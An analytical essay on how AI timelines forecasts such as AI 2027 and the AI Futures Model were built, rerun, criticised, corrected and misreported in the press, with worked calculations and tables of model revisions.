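The drawback of the website is that it runs the simulation on the project's server. A saved link works only while that server is running, and it reproduces an old result only if the server still has the old version of the model.

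### One line of models

Published models also let later forecasters keep the parts they trust and replace the rest. Four of the forecasts in this field form a single line of descent, and they share one quantity, effective compute:

$$E(t) = C(t) \times S(t)$$

$C$ is the computation used to train the largest AI, and $S$ is the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms make training ten times as efficient, $S$ rises tenfold, and the same chips do the work of ten times as many. An AI reaches a milestone when $E$ reaches the level the milestone requires.

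| Model | What it kept | What it replaced or added |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors (2020) | The comparison with the brain, from Moravec and Kurzweil | Spread probability over many possible training requirements, and let better algorithms count |
| Davidson (2023) | Cotra's way of setting the requirement | Made progress depend on research spending, and let AI take over research gradually |
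| GATE (2025) | The requirement and the gradual automation | Added a model of the wider economy, whose growth feeds back into AI |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Effective compute, gradual automation and the link between research and progress | Set the requirement from METR's time horizons, and added AI's skill at choosing research directions |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Most of the previous version | Added coding uplift and company revenue as ways to set the requirement |

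Davidson's main change was to let AI speed up the growth of $S$, which Cotra had treated as steady. In Davidson's simulations, this made the transition from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it about 2.5 times as fast.

The AI Futures Model kept this feedback but changed how it estimates the requirement. One of its developers explained that the model uses time horizons only to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and that biological anchors could have been used instead. Because this part was separate from the rest, the team could later add two alternatives. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three methods before seeing the results, and the methods gave nearly the same date. That is mildly reassuring, though one person's guesses about three related trends aren't independent.

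Other people can also update an old model with new data. Two years after Davidson's came out, a researcher who had not built it made two changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| The AI of late 2024 can already do 2.5% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

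The growth rate came from Epoch AI's measurements. The 2.5% was a judgement, and the researcher called it the more debatable change. It reduced the computation needed for full automation from $10^{36}$ operations to $2 \times 10^{32}$. With more aggressive and more conservative settings, the date ranged from 2026, which is now almost over, to 2035.

The exercise showed how much of the shift came from data and how much from opinion, which would have been impossible if Davidson had published only a date. The website's playground didn't allow fine adjustments, so the researcher worked out the year-by-year scenarios in a spreadsheet that left out the feedback from AI to research, Davidson's main contribution.

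### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR, who had worked on the time horizon measurements, found it very complex and spent about 15 hours building a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes the equations, a notebook containing the code and a list of every difference from the original. The whole model fits on two lines:

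$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln CS - \ln E_{50})\big)$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does 99% of all tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponent $\alpha$ limits the benefit. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the extra labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. $C$ is computing power, $\zeta$ sets how much it helps, and $\beta$ sets how quickly research gets harder. In the other equation, $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how fast automation spreads as effective compute grows.

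A reader can roughly check the result without the notebook. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks, that software was improving fivefold a year, and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold. Effective compute was therefore growing 13-fold a year. If that pace continued, the time to go from 37.5% of tasks to 99% would be

$$t = \frac{1}{v} \times \frac{\ln(0.99/0.01) - \ln(0.375/0.625)}{\ln 13} \approx \frac{2}{v}$$

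The middle of Kwa's range for $1/v$ is 2.85, for which the shortcut gives 5.7 years, or September 2031. The simulation's median is in 2032. The note gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, and anyone with the notebook can look into the discrepancy. But if $1/v$ is 3.6, the shortcut gives early 2033 while the simulation gives about 2036. In the simulation, growth in computing power can slow after 2029, which matters more the longer automation takes.

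Kwa left out time horizons because one parameter, the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next, could move the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He also left out the separate skill of choosing research directions, and assumed that AI never quite takes over every task. METR's note concludes from the similar results that the larger model is fairly robust to simplification. This conclusion has limited support because Kwa's parameter values were educated guesses drawn partly from other timelines models.

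### The model that fits on one line

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published an even smaller model, the coding uplift calculation, alongside its detailed one. It estimates the wait for an Automated Coder by multiplying the doubling time by the number of times the uplift minus 1 has to double. Kokotajlo's values gave a forecast of May 2028, and shortening the doubling time from five months to 3.5 gave November 2027. The table shows other combinations, all starting in August 2026 and assuming that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20.

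| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | July 2027 | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 1.5 | February 2028 | October 2028 | September 2029 |

In each column, halving the part of the speedup multiplier above 1 lengthens the wait by exactly one doubling time. A reader who thinks AI speeds up programmers by 50% today, rather than Kokotajlo's 100%, can therefore add five months to his date.

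The calculation leaves out several things the detailed model covers: growth in computing power may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and the doubling time probably shrinks as AI gets close to doing every coding task. Lifland and colleagues say the two models still give similar results, which makes the calculation a useful check on the detailed model.

A less obvious drawback of a simple model is that a forecaster can see how each input affects the date, and so can easily choose inputs that give the expected date. The team tried to set its parameters without looking at the results, but Lifland and colleagues disclose one exception: Lifland saw the small model's output before choosing his uplift values.

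### What detail costs

titotal distrusts models with many parameters, while Lifland would rather model an important factor than adjust for it by hand. Experience since 2025 gives some support to both. The revision of May 2025 answered several criticisms of the original forecast, but it also added equations for research staff and accumulated research that the team had not yet explained. titotal, who had examined the first version line by line, declined to do the same for the second, citing a lack of time and motivation, and was not keen to examine the AI Futures Model either. Each added equation may have made the forecast more realistic, but together they cost it the attention of its most productive critic.

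But a small model can produce overconfident forecasts because it omits sources of uncertainty. One of the AI Futures Model's authors thought Kwa's version gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was less certain. Small models also cover fewer questions. Kwa's doesn't predict what happens after AI surpasses human researchers. The uplift formula can't show the effect of a limit on computing power, whereas the August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run partly for that purpose.

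Publishing a small model alongside a large one avoids most of this conflict, provided the authors explain any difference between the two models' results. If they can't, the large model probably contains an assumption they haven't noticed.

### Whether anyone reruns them

About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website, but few are known to have rerun its forecast. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and titotal ran the forecast backwards. One blogger set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but didn't notice how strange the curve was and missed several other faults that titotal described. Most people who experiment with a model change its inputs and leave its structure alone, so many casual reruns may be less useful than one careful reading.

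Good extensions can also go unnoticed. The updated version of Davidson's model moved its forecast date a decade earlier. One reader was puzzled that it had received only a tenth as many votes on the forum LessWrong as a recent fictional story about an AI takeover. Two others who follow the subject said they had missed it.

Kwa is the clearest example of a reader who tried a model and then built on it, and even he needed help. He couldn't find the AI Futures Model's equations in one place, so he asked the AI system Claude to compile them, but some symbols were still undefined. He understood the model only after talking with its authors for about an hour at their office. Later he quoted the website's figure for current coding uplift, 1.6, and one of the authors told him it should have been 1.8. Nobody had updated the text after a late change to the parameter. Taking the numbers in the text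 directly from the parameter file would prevent this kind of error.

The sliders were more useful to Kwa, who noticed that a setting for time horizons also seemed to affect how long AI would take to get from automating coding to superintelligence, which it wasn't supposed to do. A developer raised that setting until the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040, and superintelligence followed 50 months later. Using a different slider to reach almost the same date also gave a gap of 50 months. The setting therefore affected the gap mainly by changing when it began, which probably mattered because computing power grows more slowly by 2040. Without a model they could both run, Kwa and the developer might have argued about this for a long time.

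Such exchanges depend on both people using the same settings. Three people have reported the date the AI Futures Model gives for the Automated Coder when time horizons grow exponentially. Kokotajlo got 2034, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum got 2042, and Kwa got 2049. Kokotajlo was using his own values for the other parameters, but readers can't tell from the dates alone what else differed between the three runs. A link to each saved forecast would let them check.

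## Inviting criticism and answering it

Few readers rebuild a model unasked, as Kwa did. Forecasters who want more scrutiny can send out drafts for review, pay people who find errors, hold contests for rival forecasts, offer bets, or work directly with people who disagree with them. These methods attract different kinds of criticism, so a forecast can get plenty of one kind while serious faults of another kind go unnoticed.

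### Review before publication

Hundreds of people read drafts of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project thanks about 80 of them by name, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI progress.

The AI 2027 team sent its timelines forecast to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but almost none of them looked at it, one of the forecast's authors wrote in a comment on Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. FutureSearch's forecasters did read it, but the team mainly wanted their parameter estimates and didn't specifically ask about the model's structure. Nobody raised the points that titotal later made. The forecast had also received only about 5% as much work as the story.

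The number of reviewers is a poor guide to how well anyone checked a particular part. Marcus received the whole website and later said he had read "a little piece of it". To keep readers from assuming that every reviewer checked everything, forecasters could list which parts each reviewer read and what they asked that person to check.

After titotal's critique appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen said it vindicated his view that work on AI risk needs traditional peer review. Mowshowitz, who had commented on a draft of *AI 2027*, called this absurd, because titotal was a peer and had just reviewed the forecast. But journal reviewers review papers before publication, and an editor independent of the authors chooses them. Most people who will ever read *AI 2027* had read it before titotal's critique appeared.

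Journals are slow. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, and the journal version came out about two and a half years later. Some of that time must have gone into analysis and writing, but a forecast that took as long from April 2025 would appear in late 2027, after the median date from its own time-horizon model. Forecasters can get much of the benefit of journal review faster by letting an outsider choose two or three reviewers and giving each of them one part of the model to check.

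### Bounties, contests and bets

The AI Futures Project also announced a programme of bets and bounties. It offered:

- $100 for finding an error
- at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast, enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario
- a bet with anyone who disagreed about a forecast

A critic can usually tell whether something is an error, but can't easily tell what would have made the team write a different story. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, addressed this problem in an earlier prize competition by publishing its own probabilities for several propositions about AI, along with the thresholds a critic had to move them past. The fund still decided whether an argument was persuasive, but critics knew how much they had to change its probabilities to win. A timelines forecaster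 could similarly offer a prize for any argument that moves their median by a year.

The contest for alternative scenarios drew attention to causes that the story left out. In the first entry, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen and used it to explain why their median was later than their most likely date. Suppose each of the three shocks has an independent 30% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.7³, or 34%, which is higher than the chance of any particular combination of shocks. The most likely story therefore has no shocks, although there is a 66% chance of at least one.

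titotal entered a scenario too, *Slopworld 2035*, about the dangers of mediocre AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo recommended it as a picture of the future titotal expects, but noted that titotal explicitly said it was not a forecast. Entries like these can widen a forecaster's view of what might happen, but they won't reveal a mistake in an equation.

Bets make people commit to probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues confirmed two in the first weeks:

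| Opponent | The team wins if | Team's possible gain | Team's possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Basch | A superhuman coder exists by the end of 2028 | $100 | $100 |
| Jan Kulveit | *AI 2027* proves at least as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* | $800 | $100 |

If $p$ is the team's chance of winning, the bet with Kulveit breaks even when

$$800p = 100(1-p)$$

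which gives $p = 1/9$, or about 11%. The team member who announced the bets joked that they were giving money away to Kulveit, which implies a probability below 11%. Kokotajlo evidently thought the odds were good. The bet with Basch breaks even at 50%, so it made sense for Kokotajlo, whose overall median was 2028, but not for Lifland, whose median was 2030. When a team bets together, it should say whose probability the bet reflects.

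Most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten such bets would have tested the forecast only once, so the team asked for conditional bets, such as bets on what would happen if the explosion did come.

The size of a bet also affects how well it shows what the bettors believe. In the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), titotal asked what advantage a large bet had over one of $50 against $250. One of the bettors, Marcus Abramovitch, replied that small bets are a cheap way to send a signal. But large bets can mislead too, because someone who bets as a hedge might accept odds that don't match their beliefs. Abramovitch's opponent treated the bet as a hedge, planning to spend any winnings on organising resistance to weakened AI companies.

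### Joint work between people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method in a 2023 experiment. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability at 20%. The 11 "sceptical" participants, mainly superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), put it at 0.12%.

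Neither side persuaded the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that if people disagreed because they lacked information or hadn't been exposed to other views, the project would have changed their beliefs much more. The project had only 22 participants, so it can't show that such discussions never work, but it is evidence against expecting two sides to agree once they have heard each other out.

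The work did help locate the disagreement. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Part of their disagreement with the concerned group was therefore about timing, which matters to anyone publishing a timelines forecast.

### How the AI 2027 exchange unfolded

The first important critic of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast was Peter Johnson, the Reddit user who had started the simulation from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. He complained that in this model even a sloth with an abacus would reach AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had added the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty way". They said the trend didn't apply to such short time horizons and that they relied more on the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which it affected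 much less.

Lifland kept talking to Johnson and revised the model. The revision, dated May, moved the median of the time-horizon method to a date about 18 months later. It went onto the website on 8 June, and Lifland later apologised for not announcing it.

Eleven days later, titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which was almost as long as the forecast itself. titotal had been writing to the team for weeks about one of its graphs, and Lifland had checked the article for factual errors before publication. The article dealt mainly with the April version because titotal had written most of it before the update.

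Lifland replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He granted that the graph wasn't typical of the model's output, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, and accepted that part of the benchmarks-and-gaps method was inconsistent. The team awarded titotal $500. Lifland still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. He also wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move the team's overall median, then crossed this out and said they plausibly could.

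In the comment, Lifland wrote that the team hadn't had time to look closely at titotal's section on how much AI speeds up research, and probably wouldn't, since it was mostly about the old version. Lifland added that the speedup seemed reasonable intuitively. The section contained the evidence of the interpolation bug, so the team had decided on the payment before it knew that titotal had exposed the model's most important coding error.

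Lifland and Kokotajlo published their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December, almost six months after the critique. They said that fixing the bug moved the median by nine months. That fix and the changes Johnson had prompted accounted for most of the overall shift from August 2027 to November 2029. After the shift, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was about 30%. Johnson also received $500, although the revision he prompted had moved the date about twice as far as the bug fix did.

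Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the faults did not make the model "bad". But measured from April 2025, the corrections moved the median from 28 months away to 55, almost doubling the expected wait. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in the spring of 2026 because of new evidence, so that change doesn't vindicate the faulty calculation.

### What the team accepted and rejected

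Lifland and Kokotajlo said they disagreed with most of the critique, but they conceded several of its main points.

| titotal's criticism | Answer | Reason or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for AI's help with research gives impossible values for the past | Accepted | It was a bug. |
| The team should have compared the model with past data | Accepted | The successor's simulations start in 2012. |
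| The RE-Bench step serves no purpose | Accepted | It was partly a result of time pressure, and the successor leaves it out. |
| The equations and parameters need more explanation | Accepted | The team promised to do better in the next release. |
| The model understates uncertainty | Partly accepted | The overall forecasts allow for uncertainty outside the model. |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Accepted, but the team thought it less important | The graph made the evidence for short timelines look weaker than the model itself would have. |
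| Superexponential growth has too much weight | Rejected | The original case was underdeveloped, but better arguments support even more weight. |
| The starting time horizon should have a range | Mostly rejected | The idea is plausible, but the effect would be small. |
| Forecasters shouldn't make large adjustments to a fitted curve by judgement | Rejected | They should adjust it if they have reason to think the trend is misleading. |
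| The write-up misrepresents the code | Rejected | Some of the wording was unclear, but none of it was false. |

The team still edited all four passages that it thought titotal might have meant by the last criticism. A passage that a careful reader misunderstands needs rewriting even if it is literally true.

The dispute about the graph was more complicated. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had cited new test results that fell close to its curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo cautioned that it was too early to tell. Lifland and Kokotajlo later noted that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so the same results would have looked even more impressive compared with that path. This is a fair answer to the charge of exaggeration, but the model didn't produce the curve, so results that match the curve can't confirm the model.

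Well after the critique, the team found an error in the graph's own code. The code was supposed to make each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier, but it applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. titotal had questioned the team about this graph for weeks without finding the error, which shows that even close scrutiny can easily miss a mistake when the code isn't public.

### Matching the reply to the criticism

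Once someone confirms a coding error, forecasters should correct it without debate and state how much that correction alone changes the result. The December reply did this well but came much too late.

If a critic thinks a parameter is wrong, the best reply is to run the model with the critic's value and publish the new date. Lifland did this for Johnson's suggestions. But when titotal asked for a range on the starting time horizon, Lifland and Kokotajlo said only that it wouldn't make much difference. Running the simulation would have shown how much. If the critic's value changes the date a lot, the forecasters should also explain why they prefer their own.

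Criticism of a model's structure is harder to answer because changing an input won't settle it. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman made one such criticism of the team's takeoff forecast. Once there is a superhuman coder, the forecast puts superintelligence about a hundred years away without AI's help, but only about a year away with it. Newman argued that this speedup requires every part of AI research to accelerate by a similar factor, and that a single bottleneck would prevent it.

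Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's reply that AIs better than the best human researchers can do everything those researchers do, so no research task would have to wait for a human. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a serious bottleneck, but thought that AIs with much better judgement might get over 100 times as much out of each experiment. His reply narrowed a general worry about bottlenecks to a specific question about computing power, though it didn't prove the forecast right. If forecasters can't answer a structural criticism this way, they may need to build a new model, and should put a warning on the old one in the meantime.

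Objections to the whole exercise call for an explanation of what the model is for and what would follow if it were wrong, rather than changes to the model. In the comments on Mowshowitz's article, Kokotajlo said that the earlier median behind the story's date was partly based on a crude version of the benchmarks-and-gaps method, and that the team would have rewritten the story if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, saw the model mainly as a sanity check and wondered whether the project would have been better without the supplements. Another commenter said that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story. A short note in the forecast about its role could have prevented this confusion.

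Forecasters can also mistake one kind of criticism for another. A coding error in the model led to titotal's objection to the speedup formula, though the objection sounded like a disagreement about structure. When a critic shows that a model produces impossible numbers, forecasters should trace those numbers through the code before deciding what kind of problem they have.

### What critics owe

titotal set a good example in several ways. The critique came with the code for its graphs, warned readers that blog posts often contain errors, and asked them to give the team time to respond. It still contained one false accusation, that the write-up left out a parameter, which Lifland's check before publication had not caught. When the team pointed this out, titotal corrected the article and apologised.

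The word "bad" in the title started a long argument. Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique but thought the title served to lower the status of *AI 2027*, since readers would have understood without it that titotal disagreed. The AI researcher Neel Nanda defended the word. He argued that many people read only the title, and that titotal was addressing the public after discussing the details with the team in private. A commenter added that *AI 2027* had used a gripping story and a publicity campaign to raise the status of its views, so it was inconsistent to object when a critic tried to lower that status.

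The word fairly summarized titotal's view, and the article gave detailed reasons for it. But the word also encouraged an argument about whether the model deserved the label, which no test can settle. A title saying that the model contradicted past data would have been just as blunt, and the model's authors could have checked whether it was true.

Mowshowitz also listed titotal's earlier posts, many of them sceptical about AI, as a hint of possible bias. A critic's motives can be a reason to check their work more carefully, but they don't affect whether a bug exists.

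Some readers thought titotal should have offered a better forecast. One asked which "less shoddy toy models" people should use for their life decisions instead. Another reader replied that anyone who wants to rely on models should consult many of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give very little weight to *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo challenged others to do better but said that criticism alone was also helpful.

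A critic can show that a formula gives impossible values without offering a rival forecast, but a critic who says that a date is much too early should give at least a rough probability of their own. Lifland noted that titotal never said how likely AGI was by 2030, so readers couldn't tell how much the two disagreed. Giving a wide range would have avoided most of the false confidence that titotal feared from precise forecasts.

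### Whether small bounties are enough

Money doesn't seem to have motivated titotal, who had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to examine the code when the story kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. The work took an unknown amount of spare time. If it took 50 hours, $500 comes to $10 an hour, and the published terms had promised only $100 per error. Few experts would do this kind of work for that pay alone.

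Small bounties can still show that criticism is welcome. One commenter, who disagreed with Lifland about the use of precise probabilities, thanked him for seeking out critiques and taking the time to respond. The payments may also encourage people to report errors they have already found, but they are much less likely to get an expert to start reading.

*AI 2027* drew close scrutiny because it was famous. Mowshowitz advises anyone who wants peer review to "earn it with views". But then errors come to light only after a large audience has seen the result, and less famous forecasts may contain equally large errors that nobody has found. Mowshowitz thinks most claims about AI's future would fail much faster under the same scrutiny. The known faults in *AI 2027* are therefore weak evidence that it was worse than its rivals, most of which have had fewer careful readers.

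Paying people to review a forecast before publication would be a better way to find such errors. Two experienced modellers working 20 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $4,000, less than two of the team's prizes for alternative scenarios. These reviewers would have had a good chance of finding the main problems, since Johnson exposed one by changing a single input and titotal exposed another by running the simulation backwards. Bounties could then reward people for finding what the reviewers missed, with larger payments for errors that move the forecast further. At $100 for each month an error moved the median, titotal would have earned $900 for finding the interpolation bug.

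Forecasters also need both critics who expect faster progress than they do and critics who expect slower progress. Mowshowitz noticed that titotal tended to treat uncertainty as a reason to expect slower progress, although it could equally mean faster progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that *AI 2027* was rarely criticized for not going far enough. People who think a date is too early have more reason to look for errors that make it too early, and may overlook errors that make it too late. At least one paid reviewer should therefore be someone who expects AI to progress faster than forecast.

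## Presenting the result to people who will see one number

A paid reviewer will read a forecast's equations, but most people will see only a single year in a headline. A simulation gives a probability for every date, so somebody has to choose one date to represent the forecast. If the forecasters don't make that choice clear, journalists and podcast hosts will make it for them.

### How 2027 became the prediction

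Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when he and his colleagues started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. He moved the median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The title stayed the same, although 2027 was by then only his most likely year.

The team did say that the date was uncertain. Scott Alexander subtitled the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo has pointed out that the scenario's first footnote put the authors' medians somewhat later than the dates in the story. Retellings tended to leave this out. Introducing Kokotajlo on the podcast *Interesting Times*, the columnist Ross Douthat told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". Douthat kept the "may", but listeners couldn't tell whether it meant a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

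The choice between mode and median matters most when a forecast changes. Suppose a forecaster publishes the first set of probabilities below, then learns that everything will take exactly one year longer.

| Year of arrival | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% |
| 2027 | 20% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 15% |
| 2030 | 8% | 12% |
| 2031 | 7% | 8% |
| Later | 28% | 35% |

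In the first forecast, the mode is 2027. The median is 2029, because the cumulative probability is 45% at the end of 2028 and 57% a year later. In the revised forecast, both are one year later, at 2028 and 2030. But a reporter who remembers the old mode and reads the new median will write that the forecast has moved from 2027 to 2030, a delay of three years instead of one. The mode was also a weak prediction, since the forecaster gave 2027 only a 20% chance.

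The most likely single course of events has no major shocks, which is still a good reason to set a story in the modal year. But one commenter thought that a year between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer and made it harder to mock if 2027 passed quietly. One of the scenario's authors replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was fine, provided the team was open about it.

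That rule seems reasonable for choosing when a story takes place, but a title needs a stricter one because many people will remember only the title. A reader suggested renaming the scenario. The team shared the reader's worry but thought renaming was a drastic way to repeat something it had said from the start, so it planned to add a second scenario set in 2032, to match Lifland's median. Two scenarios with different years in their titles would be harder to mistake for a single prediction.

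### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026, soon after the AI Futures Model came out, several newspapers made the same mistake as the reporter, along with some new ones. The Guardian wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that his new date for superintelligence was 2034. The Irish Examiner ran the same story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie repeated the comparison a day later.

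The business magazine Inc went further in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opened with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Even in the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and humanity doesn't die out until 2030, in one of the possible endings.

The AI Futures Project replied the same month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the errors by type.

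| Error | Outlets the team named |
|---|---|
| Implying that the team had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's result at median parameter values | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | Washington Post |
| Taking the website's default settings for Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

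A result at median parameter values is a different statistic from the median of the simulation, so the newspapers were choosing among three statistics.

The last error, mistaking Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's, was probably the easiest for journalists to make. The model's website showed results for Lifland's parameters by default, with a note in the top left corner explaining this. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. Both men had moved their dates later, but by much less than the seven years in the headlines.

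| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| The comparison in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The team accepted a small part of the blame. It said that comparing modes with medians was wrong "but tricky", because it had not shown its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and published a history of both men's medians since 2018, with a table that lists modes, medians and model results separately. It had also recently added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

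Changing the default prevents one mix-up and allows the reverse one, in which a reporter takes Kokotajlo's settings for Lifland's view. Printing the forecaster's name beside the date would prevent both. To be comparable with another date, a forecast date needs five labels:

- the event
- the person whose forecast it is
- the statistic, such as mode or median
- whether it is a model's result or the person's overall view
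- the day on which the person held that view

The move from 2027 to 2034 confused at least three of these.

Corrections reach fewer people than the original story. In October 2026, nine months after the team's post, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. He had never given 2034 as his median. By then he had also been moving his dates earlier for months, and his latest median for an Automated Coder was November 2027. The article appeared on a minor website, so it can't show how common the mistake still is, but it does show that people can attach a precise label like "median" to a wrong number as they repeat it.

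### The graph that the model did not draw

A graph can also reduce a forecast to a single path. On the *AI 2027* website, a box explaining why the team expected a superhuman coder in early 2027 contained the widely shared graph of time horizons whose curve titotal couldn't find in the model's code. The accompanying text began with the timelines forecast and then presented the curve as "the capability progression in our scenario", so readers had good reason to think the published model had produced it.

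The team had drawn a simpler curve and adjusted it to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. Replacing it with a real run of the model was on Lifland's to-do list, but he ran out of time before the launch.

titotal found other faults in the graph. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team explained that horizons of a couple of seconds were too short to be meaningful. titotal was unconvinced, because the graph kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds, and because putting the missing models back made the curve fit worse.

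The error in the graph's own code changed the curve's shape. The code was meant to make doublings of the horizon 15% easier, but it made doublings of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier instead. For a horizon in minutes, the logarithm doubles between 4 and 16 and again between 16 and 256, so the code treated two real doublings as one step and the next four as another. The resulting curve rose too fast in 2025 but was close to the intended one by the start of 2027. The curve was at the edge of the range even among the model's runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story.

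titotal called it a "false graph", and a commenter called its inclusion deceptive. The main complaint was that Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new test results close to the curve as support for the forecast.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the bug and for not using a real run. They also argued that the mistake had understated their case. Suppose, for example, that on some date the model's typical run had a horizon of 20 minutes, the curve on the graph showed 30, and a new AI measured 30. The forecast would look exactly right on the graph, but the AI would be ahead of what the model predicted, which is a reason to expect a superhuman coder sooner.

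So the graph did understate the evidence for short timelines, as they say. But it overstated how accurate the forecasters had been, and Alexander and Kokotajlo were pointing to that accuracy. The authors also concede that the new results were minor evidence and mostly concerned how fast horizons were doubling. The results provided little evidence on whether each doubling was getting shorter, which was the controversial part of the prediction.

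This was more likely the result of haste than of an intention to deceive. The caption described the 15% rule, and the real model would have better served someone trying to exaggerate the case for short timelines. The effect on readers was the same either way. The website now has a revised graph, with a notice that the team has edited it, showing the old curve next to real runs.

### Signals of rigour

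titotal's worry that casual readers would mistake data and graphs for proof of rigour extended to the rest of the presentation, including the long supplements and the hundreds of reviewers.

Lifland partly agreed. He recalled that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He thought this was mostly fair but could see how people might misread it. As one critic explained, the research had informed the forecasts, but the forecasts did not follow from it, and citing its length suggests that they did. A long supplement is evidence of effort, but readers can't tell from its length whether the date rests on the hundred pages of data or on one guess in the middle of them.

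Lists of reviewers have a similar weakness. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article had seen dozens and perhaps hundreds of people comment on successive drafts of the story, and called the review the most intense they had come across for any big writing project. That is a good reason to trust that the story had met many objections, but it doesn't show how many reviewers checked the timelines model.

Alexander opened his launch post with a different credential, the scenario that Kokotajlo had written in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Alexander wrote, "He got it all right," and then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not appear. A record like this is better evidence than page counts or reviewers' names because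 it can be checked against what happened. But it belongs to one member of the team, and it shows skill at imagining a sequence of events rather than at building a simulation.

### What a disclaimer should contain

The team acknowledged its uncertainty on the front page, where it described the scenario as a best guess "informed by" trends, wargames and expert feedback, and in a box where it called predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task". But the page with the timelines forecast had no such warning until the team added its note about intuitive judgement, about eight months after publication. In that note, the team also said that uncertainty was high and that there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

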